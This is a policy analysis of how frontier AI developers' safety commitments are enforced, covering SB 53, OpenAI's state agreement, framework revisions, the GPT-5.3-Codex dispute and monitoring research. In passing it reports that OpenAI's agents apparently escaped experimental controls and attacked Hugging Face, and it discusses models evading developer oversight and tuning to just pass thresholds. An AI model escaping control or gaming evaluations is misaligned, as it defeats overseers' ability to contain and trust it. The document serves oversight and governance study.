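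The agreement that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI puts this into practice mainly through the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information it receives. The company and the nonprofit must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company's board must consider only the organisation's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when it decides safety and security issues.

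These clauses preserve the committee's power but do not require the committee to use it. If the committee approved every release after a five-minute discussion, OpenAI could still say it had kept the arrangement the agreement describes. The rule about the mission is similarly weak, because a court would have to establish what directors were considering when they voted, and directors would rarely record that they had put profit first. The agreement also commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which almost any safety work would satisfy.

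The attorney general's rights to information concern OpenAI's structure more than its models. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't specify how many days.

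OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" for these meetings. That phrase might cover a serious laboratory accident, but the agreement does not expressly require OpenAI to report one or to announce a model release beforehand.

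The agreement contains only a few sentences on enforcement. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes, neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and the attorney general reserves all his rights. The agreement sets no penalty, no deadline for correcting a breach and no schedule of outside checks. Because it is not a court order, OpenAI could be held in contempt only if the attorney general first persuaded the court to issue an order and OpenAI then disobeyed that order.

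His decision not to object depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so false information could give him grounds to reopen the matter. But he had the most leverage before the restructuring, when OpenAI still wanted him not to object. Reversing it now would be slow and disruptive, and a judge might hesitate to order that over a breach of one safety clause.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, supervises the nonprofit because it is incorporated there. Her statement of no objection to the restructuring set similar terms for the nonprofit's control and the safety committee. Two officials can therefore hold OpenAI to these arrangements, which do not bind other developers.

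### When a voluntary statement becomes actionable

The FTC can bring a deception case against a company that has signed no safety commitments if the company makes materially misleading statements on its website, in blog posts or in system cards (the reports that developers publish alongside their models). The FTC's first case against a company usually ends in an order, with civil penalties only if the company violates it. A developer could therefore deceive the public about its testing once without paying a civil penalty to the FTC.

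California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It lets public prosecutors obtain money more quickly because they can seek civil penalties in the first case. To show that a practice is fraudulent, a prosecutor must prove that it is likely to deceive members of the public, but not that the company intended to deceive them or that any particular person relied on the statement.

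The state's suit against OpenAI applies this theory. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI made that assurance, it was describing its own practice, and a court can compare that description with internal records. According to IBTimes UK, the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, along with injunctions and any profits gained through the alleged misconduct.

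The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A prosecutor can still base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a violation of SB 53, because California courts treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice. If the invented developer broke its framework, the attorney general could seek the $1 million penalty under SB 53 and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. The injunction might matter more, because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money, while a developer that disobeys an injunction risks contempt. Prosecutors could also bring such a claim against smaller frontier developers, which SB 53's penalties don't cover.

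Private parties might also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money or property because of a practice seek an injunction and restitution. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's own penalty, but the law has no equivalent of New York's clause on private suits, and it preserves remedies under existing law. A customer would still have to connect a financial loss to the breach, and someone who paid for a chatbot would struggle to show that a skipped biological weapons test had cost them anything.

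Other states have similar laws with different penalties. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI encouraged harm, including self-harm and violence, while "falsely assuring users it was safe". The case mostly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, which SB 53 would rarely cover. It shows that a company's general safety claims can expose it to lawsuits even in states with no frontier AI statute.

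A company can reduce its exposure under deception law by promising less, which weakens that law as a way to enforce safety. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Prosecutors can then compare these specific statements with the company's conduct.

### The White House accord

In late September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington to endorse what Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as a federal vision favouring self-regulation over government oversight. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that, according to Associated Press and Forbes, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary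 and no court can enforce it.

On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53 by calling for an external auditor, which California does not require large developers to hire. But a company that signed the accord and never appointed an auditor would not break the law by that omission alone. If it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls, the FTC or a state could pursue the claim as deceptive. SB 53 might also apply if the claim concerned the management of catastrophic risk. The accord's terms could become binding if a company copied them into its published framework, or if a federal agency wrote them into a contract.

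### Whether federal law could displace the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (displaces) it. Congress could therefore pass a statute removing the duties California imposes, but *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without new legislation from Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy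 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

Neither measure repeals SB 53, and a developer that relied on them to ignore the statute would be taking a considerable risk. The measures may still affect what states are willing to enact. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a notice-based version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department, though other pressures may have contributed.

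SB 53 also lets developers choose to follow federal rules instead of state ones for incident reporting, if the Office of Emergency Services has designated a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict. A developer that makes this choice and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law, so it could be penalized in California for not following federal guidance that has no penalty of its own.

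The most direct threat to the state laws has been the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both deal with risk transparency and incident reporting.

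After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. If Congress passed such a law, courts might have to decide which state rules were more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline would be easy to compare with a ten-day federal one, but a state law with a shorter deadline and a smaller fine would be much harder to rank.

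## How wording and revision affect whether a breach can be shown

SB 53 makes a large developer liable for failing to follow its own framework, so a case depends on the framework's wording on the day of the alleged breach. The developer chooses that wording and can change it later.

### What makes a commitment checkable

An outsider can most easily check a commitment that specifies who must act, what triggers the duty, what they must do, by when, and what record they must leave. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' frameworks and found examples of developers loosening each of the first four.

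One developer replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", which leaves an investigator unsure whom to question. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The next version refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which nobody could measure without first choosing a rate. Elsewhere, a safety case (a written argument that a model is safe enough) that "will be updated" was changed to one that "may be updated if deemed necessary". Microsoft now promises to discuss its framework every twelve months instead of every six, which is a weaker commitment but no harder to check.

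The invented commitment from the start names no person and requires no record. A checkable version might be:

> Before anyone outside the company can use a new or updated model, our head of biosecurity will run the 200-question test posted on our website with the model's refusals switched off. If the model answers more than 120 questions correctly, we will not release it until outside testers have made 1,000 attempts to get past our filter and fewer than five have succeeded. The head of biosecurity will sign and date both results before release, and we will keep them for five years.

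An uncheckable version might be:

> We are committed to rigorous evaluation of biological risks where appropriate, and may delay deployment if we judge that our safeguards do not sufficiently reduce them.

Under the first version, an investigator could ask for the signed results, and if the company had none, that alone would be a breach. The second version requires no test, so an enforcer would have to show that the company never made the judgement that version describes, or made it in bad faith.

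The checkable version could still be a bad commitment. Its 200 questions may not accurately measure what a novice could do with the model, and the company could train a model to score 119. The commitment also doesn't cover models that only staff use.

A precise figure in a commitment at least lets outsiders notice when a company's conduct doesn't match it. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher's article for the AI watchdog the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Its June 2026 framework replaced the figure with a general test of whether each risk is acceptable, and Zhu found no published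 explanation of the change.

Companies can also dispute whether a duty was triggered. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher suspects that the updated mode was already running on 3.1 Pro. Outsiders cannot tell which model it used without Google's internal records.

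### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI handles the most severe risks.

The framework has a table listing dangerous capabilities, the risk each creates and the safeguards OpenAI will apply. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment (a model working towards ends its developer did not intend) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. According to the risk column, such a model could get around OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

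Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project claimed OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, and said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model.

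The critics' reading is more natural, because the column that states the duty contains no condition. A separate table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any of the main categories, so the cybersecurity clause would add little if it too applied only to autonomous models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, so at least one reader saw the clause as distinctive long before the dispute. OpenAI can argue from the purpose of the safeguards, since the risk they address, as the clause's own table describes it, depends partly on autonomy. That table also calls the safeguards "guidelines".

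OpenAI might also have argued that the model never reached the threshold, since its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the High classification as a precaution taken without definitive evidence. But in the same passage OpenAI announces that it is "activating the associated safeguards", which would have weakened that argument.

Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, someone would still have to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on stand-in tests. The Midas Project answered that the company could not rule out autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. An enforcer that has to prove a capability nobody can definitively measure will probably lose. If the clause had required safeguards *unless* tests ruled out autonomy, the same uncertainty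 would have counted against OpenAI.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The caption of Bonta's later complaint against OpenAI omits SB 53, but that doesn't show whether his office examined the release and found the wording too uncertain or never looked at it.

The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard for its internal models. By November OpenAI was making a much clearer claim. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors all internal deployments of its frontier models that use tools. An investigator with access to OpenAI's logs could test that claim without first deciding what "long-range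 autonomy" means.

### Measuring unannounced revisions

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how much a reader would learn about a framework's revision from the developer's own account of it, such as a changelog or blog post. The study collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had revised theirs. The comparison produced a list of 710 commitments, each coded as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or added.

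Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Each material change then fell into one of three groups:

- **Announced:** the account told readers that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog did this when it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models.
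- **Partially announced:** the account mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not what happened to it. Microsoft's changelog mentioned "adjusting" how often it would review its framework but not that reviews would become rarer.
- **Silent:** the account did not identify the change. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling research and government access from outside, and weakened this to a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned it.

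The four xAI pairs had no account at all, which left eight pairs with 392 material changes between them. Developers announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and left 118 silent. Zhu's strict measure treats a partial announcement as a failure to announce, while the lenient measure does not:

> Strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64 percent
>
> Lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30 percent

Across all 12 pairs, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, and 75 percent of those changes weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. It includes changes that weakened a commitment in one respect but strengthened it in another. Without those changes, the share is 70 percent.

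Under the strict measure, developers failed to announce 70 percent of weakenings but only 52 percent of strengthenings. Zhu suggests that this fits Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling, but cautions that it is not evidence about motive. Under the lenient measure, the figures are about 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings. Developers were therefore about as likely to leave out a strengthening entirely as a weakening, but they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention.

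Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, produced the first set of codes. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45 and changing one. Repeat runs by the same model agreed closely on which changes were material. But two other Claude models scored only about 0.6 for agreement with the final codes on whether a change was announced, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Zhu was the only human coder, and had also written the rules and held the hypothesis.

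These weaknesses affect the lenient figure most. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict figure fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Counting by section rather than by commitment also changes the results, to 49 percent under the strict measure and 20 percent under the lenient one. Nobody has made the same count for other regulated industries, so it's unclear whether these rates are unusually high.

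Anyone who has both versions of a framework can find an unannounced change by comparing them, but outsiders do not always know that there are two versions. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a file that was still labeled version 1.1, and Zhu found two material changes in it. One altered what would stop Meta from releasing a model. An investigator who used the wrong "version 1.1" could therefore compare Meta's conduct with a promise it had not yet made or had already dropped.

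The simplest solution is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published one when it moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it marked all five material changes. By the strict measure, the written summaries published with it announced only three of them. California requires developers to publish a justification for material changes, and the EU's code asks for a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed, but neither requires a list of every change. Zhu proposes that both should, with the direction of each change stated. A company could comply and still bury an important edit among hundreds of trivial ones, but an investigator would have the full list.

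### Separate documents for legal compliance

On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates it as the framework that SB 53 requires, and it also serves as a public summary of the framework required by the EU's code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

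| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier | Covers some, for the risk that they get around oversight |
| Models with High cybersecurity capability | Specific requirements on security, misuse and misalignment | "Appropriate" mitigations |
| Models with the most dangerous capabilities | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Development may continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable |
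| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it decides a model warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Manipulation of the public | Left to other policies | Covered, with an approach still in development |

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. That description is fair on safeguards. The two documents define the dangerous levels of cyber and biological capability in nearly the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework attaches particular safeguards to each level. The documents differ less on outside testing than the group suggests, because both let OpenAI decide when it is warranted. The newer document adds some duties, such as publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update.

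If the newer document alone counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the Midas Project could not make the same argument about a model released today, because that document lacks the clause the argument relied on. An enforcer might respond that the newer document describes itself and the Preparedness Framework as together setting out OpenAI's practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on governance. No court has considered this. The state could still bring a case if OpenAI misled the public about following the Preparedness Framework, since the bans on misleading statements apply whichever document OpenAI chose for compliance.

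Anthropic had already separated its documents in this way. It published the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

Anthropic's commitment on security audits gained legal force when it moved from the Responsible Scaling Policy to the compliance framework, but it lost most of the detail that an investigator could have checked. Version 2.2 of the policy committed Anthropic to develop plans for auditing its security, which were expected to include sample checks of whether controls worked and tests by prominent outside experts. The compliance framework, in the passages that Zhu reproduces, states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently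 reviewed".

Anthropic has also revised the binding document to follow the voluntary one. Its changelog lists three revisions between March and July 2026. Each changed risk tiers or thresholds, and the last aligned one threshold with a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic's site no longer offered the three earlier versions. An attorney general could demand them, but an employee wondering whether a release in April had broken the rules would have only the changelog.

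Companies have legitimate reasons to keep two documents. OpenAI points out that its policy may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on legal computing thresholds. If a company could be penalized for breaking any sentence of its most ambitious policy, it might also cut the ambitious sentences, and the public would lose a useful statement of what the company thinks safety requires. But with two documents, the one enforceable under SB 53 is the one the company wrote with penalties in mind.

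### Anthropic's case for flexibility

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Under the old version, if a model in training became as capable as one that required a higher security standard, Anthropic would pause training until it met that standard. Under the new version, Anthropic promises a delay only when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

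An investigator could have checked the old promise using Anthropic's own test results and security records. Checking the new one would also require evidence about rivals' unreleased models and about what Anthropic believed.

Anthropic did announce this change. Gallagher recounts that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic said it wanted commitments it could keep on its own that were "difficult but still achievable", and it set out separately what the whole industry should do. The announcement covered the rest of the revision less completely. Of the revision's 86 material changes, Zhu classed 58 as not clearly announced under the strict measure, and 27 as silent even under the lenient one. The 27 included the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger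 safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. In remarks quoted by Gallagher, he said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model was dangerous, it might have had to slow down while its rivals did not. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

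His argument is serious because the old policy combined a strict consequence with a trigger that left room for judgement. Anyone who wanted to avoid the consequence had a strong reason to dispute that the trigger had been met, and outsiders would have struggled to detect a biased judgement. A company that can admit a model is dangerous without halting its business may report its test results more honestly. But he is explaining his own company's retreat, and his account doesn't show that reporting has become more honest since.

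Anthropic could have relieved the same pressure by giving the judgement to outside testers and keeping the pause. But that would not have addressed Kaplan's concern about competitors. If a careful company stops and its rivals carry on, a less careful one may develop the dangerous capability anyway. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost. On their view, version 3.0 only revealed that the pause had never been credible.

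The Preparedness Framework's provision on competitors is easier to check. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last two conditions are open to dispute, but a company that lowered its safeguards without saying so publicly would clearly have broken the first.

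A more general argument for letting developers revise their promises is that early frameworks set thresholds for abilities no model yet had, using tests nobody had tried on such models, so some thresholds were bound to be wrong. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that it is a strength that SB 53 does not prescribe standards, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to keep up. Revisions can also make a framework stricter. When Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework, it strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven.

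### Whether a promise binds if its maker can rewrite it

A sceptic could say that a company free to change its promise is bound only to do what it already wants. American contract law has a similar idea, the illusory promise, which courts won't enforce because the person making it keeps complete freedom over whether to perform. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

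OpenAI's promise to halt development at the most dangerous level, which it calls "Critical", is open to this objection even without a revision, because the company can end the halt by specifying adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company paused some training and evaluation and was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

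Not For Private Gain objected in September that OpenAI had since classified Astra as Critical without updating the framework to set out the safeguards. By then, OpenAI had described measures such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access. It could argue that it had specified safeguards by describing these measures, because the clause does not require safeguards to appear in the framework or be approved by anyone else. An enforcer would therefore find it hard to show that OpenAI had resumed development too early.

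A promise that can be changed still applies until someone changes it. A team that skips a test to meet a deadline has broken the framework in force that day, and a revision the following week does not undo the breach. Revising a framework also takes some organisation. At OpenAI, for example, the legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and material ones go to the Safety and Security Committee. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose because OpenAI did not amend the clause before releasing the model, and instead explained its reading of the clause at release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low bar because a company may change its plan as needed, so long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

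Being able to rewrite its commitments therefore protects a company much more when it plans to depart from them than when it drifts into a breach. Even a planned change leaves evidence, because removing a clause shortly before a release suggests that someone knew the model would breach it. California's 30-day period for publishing changes makes that evidence harder to use. A developer could adopt a weaker framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new text weeks later. An enforcer would then need internal records to show which version applied at release.

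This is less of a problem for duties that a developer cannot change just by editing its own framework, such as those in OpenAI's agreement with California or the EU's AI Act.

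## Monitoring: reports, inspections and informants

A framework's wording determines what counts as a breach, but an enforcer also has to learn what the developer did. Monitoring means collecting information about an actor's conduct continuously or repeatedly, whereas an audit is a bounded examination that ends in a conclusion. Monitors can get information from the actor's own reports, officials who inspect or demand records, insiders, and outsiders who read what the actor publishes.

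| Source | Who controls the information | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's own reports | The actor, which gathers the facts and writes the report | Whatever the actor fails to notice, doesn't record or leaves out |
| Inspections and information demands | Officials choose what to look at, but the actor holds the records | Conduct between visits, and records nobody thought to request |
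| Insiders | Individual employees, each of whom sees part of the business | Facts known to very few people, or to people afraid to speak |
| Outsiders reading public material | The actor, which decides what to publish | Almost anything internal |

Suppose the hypothetical developer skips its biological weapons test before a release. Its own report will reveal this only if the company admits it or leaves an obvious gap. An official could ask for the test results but would need some reason to ask about this model. The company's biosecurity team would know at once. Outsiders would have only the published report, in which the company might say it "assessed" the model without explaining how.

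### Why a company would report its own breach

A company that reports its own breach gives up the chance of going undetected. It can still be better off if the authority imposes lower fines for breaches that companies report than for those it has to find. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added this kind of self-reporting to an economic model in which an authority detects only some offenders.

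Imagine that the developer would pay $1 million if the authority discovered the skipped test, and that the detection probability is 20 percent. Staying silent then costs, on average:

> 0.20 × $1,000,000 = $200,000

If the authority accepts $190,000 from any company that admits skipping the test, reporting costs slightly less than the $200,000 a company expects to pay if it stays silent. This barely weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to skip the test still expects to pay $190,000.

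Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect the offenders who report. Suppose 60 out of 100 companies have broken a rule, and an inspection always reveals a breach. To give each offender a 20 percent chance of detection, the authority must inspect 20 companies. If all 60 offenders report themselves, it can keep that chance at 20 percent by inspecting only eight of the remaining 40. Self-reporting also reduces offenders' risk, because they pay a known sum instead of facing the chance of a much larger fine. A small company that a $1 million fine would bankrupt might pay somewhat more than the expected fine of $200,000 for that certainty.

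In this example the eight inspections find nothing, because every offender has already reported. If an authority cancelled them to save money and the detection probability fell to 5 percent, not reporting would cost only $50,000 on average. A company that cared only about cost would then stop paying $190,000 to report.

A confession can also cost a developer more than the fine. Suppose news of the skipped test would cost the developer another $300,000 in lost customers and lawsuits. Reporting would then cost $490,000 for certain, while silence would cost $260,000 on average (0.20 × $1,300,000). Even waiving the fine would not persuade the company to report, since the publicity alone would cost more than staying silent. Confidentiality can reduce this problem. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot get them through a records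 request.

Otherwise SB 53 makes little use of this theory. Its duty to report incidents doesn't cover a skipped test. The attorney general could ask for a smaller penalty for a developer that admits breaking its framework, but the law doesn't guarantee one. Companies have a clearer reason to come forward under the EPA policy that Short and Toffel studied, which reduces penalties for companies that disclose and correct their own violations.

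The theory of self-reporting assumes that offenders know what they have done. But a manager may not know that a team ran only half a test, and a duty to report whatever the company discovers gives the manager a reason not to ask. Someone outside the company, or at least outside the team, still has to check the team's work.

### Whether inspections change conduct

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so inspected companies can look worse than others even when inspections help. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided much of this problem in a 2012 study of workplace safety in California, because regulators there had randomly chosen some companies in high-injury industries for inspection.

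According to the U.S. Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* compared 409 randomly inspected companies with 409 similar companies that had not recently been inspected, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by an average of 9.5 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent, compared with the other group. The study found no effect on sales, employment, credit ratings or the companies' survival.

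Levine (2012) told Congress that the analysis resembled that of a clinical trial. The Department of Labor is more cautious and rates the causal evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't have the list regulators had drawn the companies from, so they built the comparison group by matching companies on industry, region and other characteristics. That group might include companies that regulators selected but inspectors never visited. Still, the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused at least part of the fall in injuries.

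A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), found a similar effect for inspections that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration had allocated at random. Each inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent.

Companies in the California study were selected for inspection at random and could hardly have predicted the visits, so the results show that inspections can work without a known schedule. But the study did not compare these visits with announced ones, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from surprise. An inspector who points out an unguarded machine might prevent an injury even if the company knew the date of the visit.

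### Choosing whom to inspect

More inspections don't always produce much more compliance. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to increase inspections of polluting factories. (A separate Gujarat experiment changed the way private auditors worked.)

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre behind the project, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 high-polluting plants to receive extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average. The regulator could not choose which plants got the additional visits. The plants assigned extra inspections received more than twice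 as many inspections as the comparison group.

Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When it used its own judgement, the regulator might inspect the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one visit. Using the experimental data in a model of the regulator's choices, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

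The threefold difference comes from simulations, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The regulator's judgement was still valuable because random selection used even less information.

Johnson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about American workplaces. They estimate that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many, which is useful because a regulator can predict injuries more easily than it can predict the effect of an inspection.

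Targeting also has a weakness, since a plant that looks clean on paper can expect few inspections. A regulator could direct most of its visits at likely offenders and choose the rest at random, so that no company could be sure of avoiding inspection. Frontier AI has far fewer companies than Gujarat has factories, so a regulator could plausibly inspect all of them. It would instead need to choose which models, teams and weeks of records to examine within each company.

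### Checks on a known date

The EPA requires American counties to keep fine particles in the air below national limits. Many official monitoring sites measure these particles only once every six days, and the agency publishes each year's schedule in advance. Anyone who wants to appear compliant therefore knows which days to reduce pollution.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, checked whether people did so by using satellite measurements of air quality around the sites from 2001 to 2013, on both monitored and unmonitored days. The satellite measured how much particles in the air weakened sunlight. Its readings did not come from the ground monitors, so switching off a monitor or filtering the air around it would not have distorted the satellite readings in the same way.

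Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, about the same gap as between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no gap around sites that measured pollution every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor that sampled once every six days was retired. The weather or some other regular cycle is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The gap was much larger than average when a county was at risk of breaking the rules, which is when monitoring matters most for enforcement. It exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, but almost disappeared when the same county had recently had clean air. A regulator that looked only at the average might therefore conclude that the schedule did little harm.

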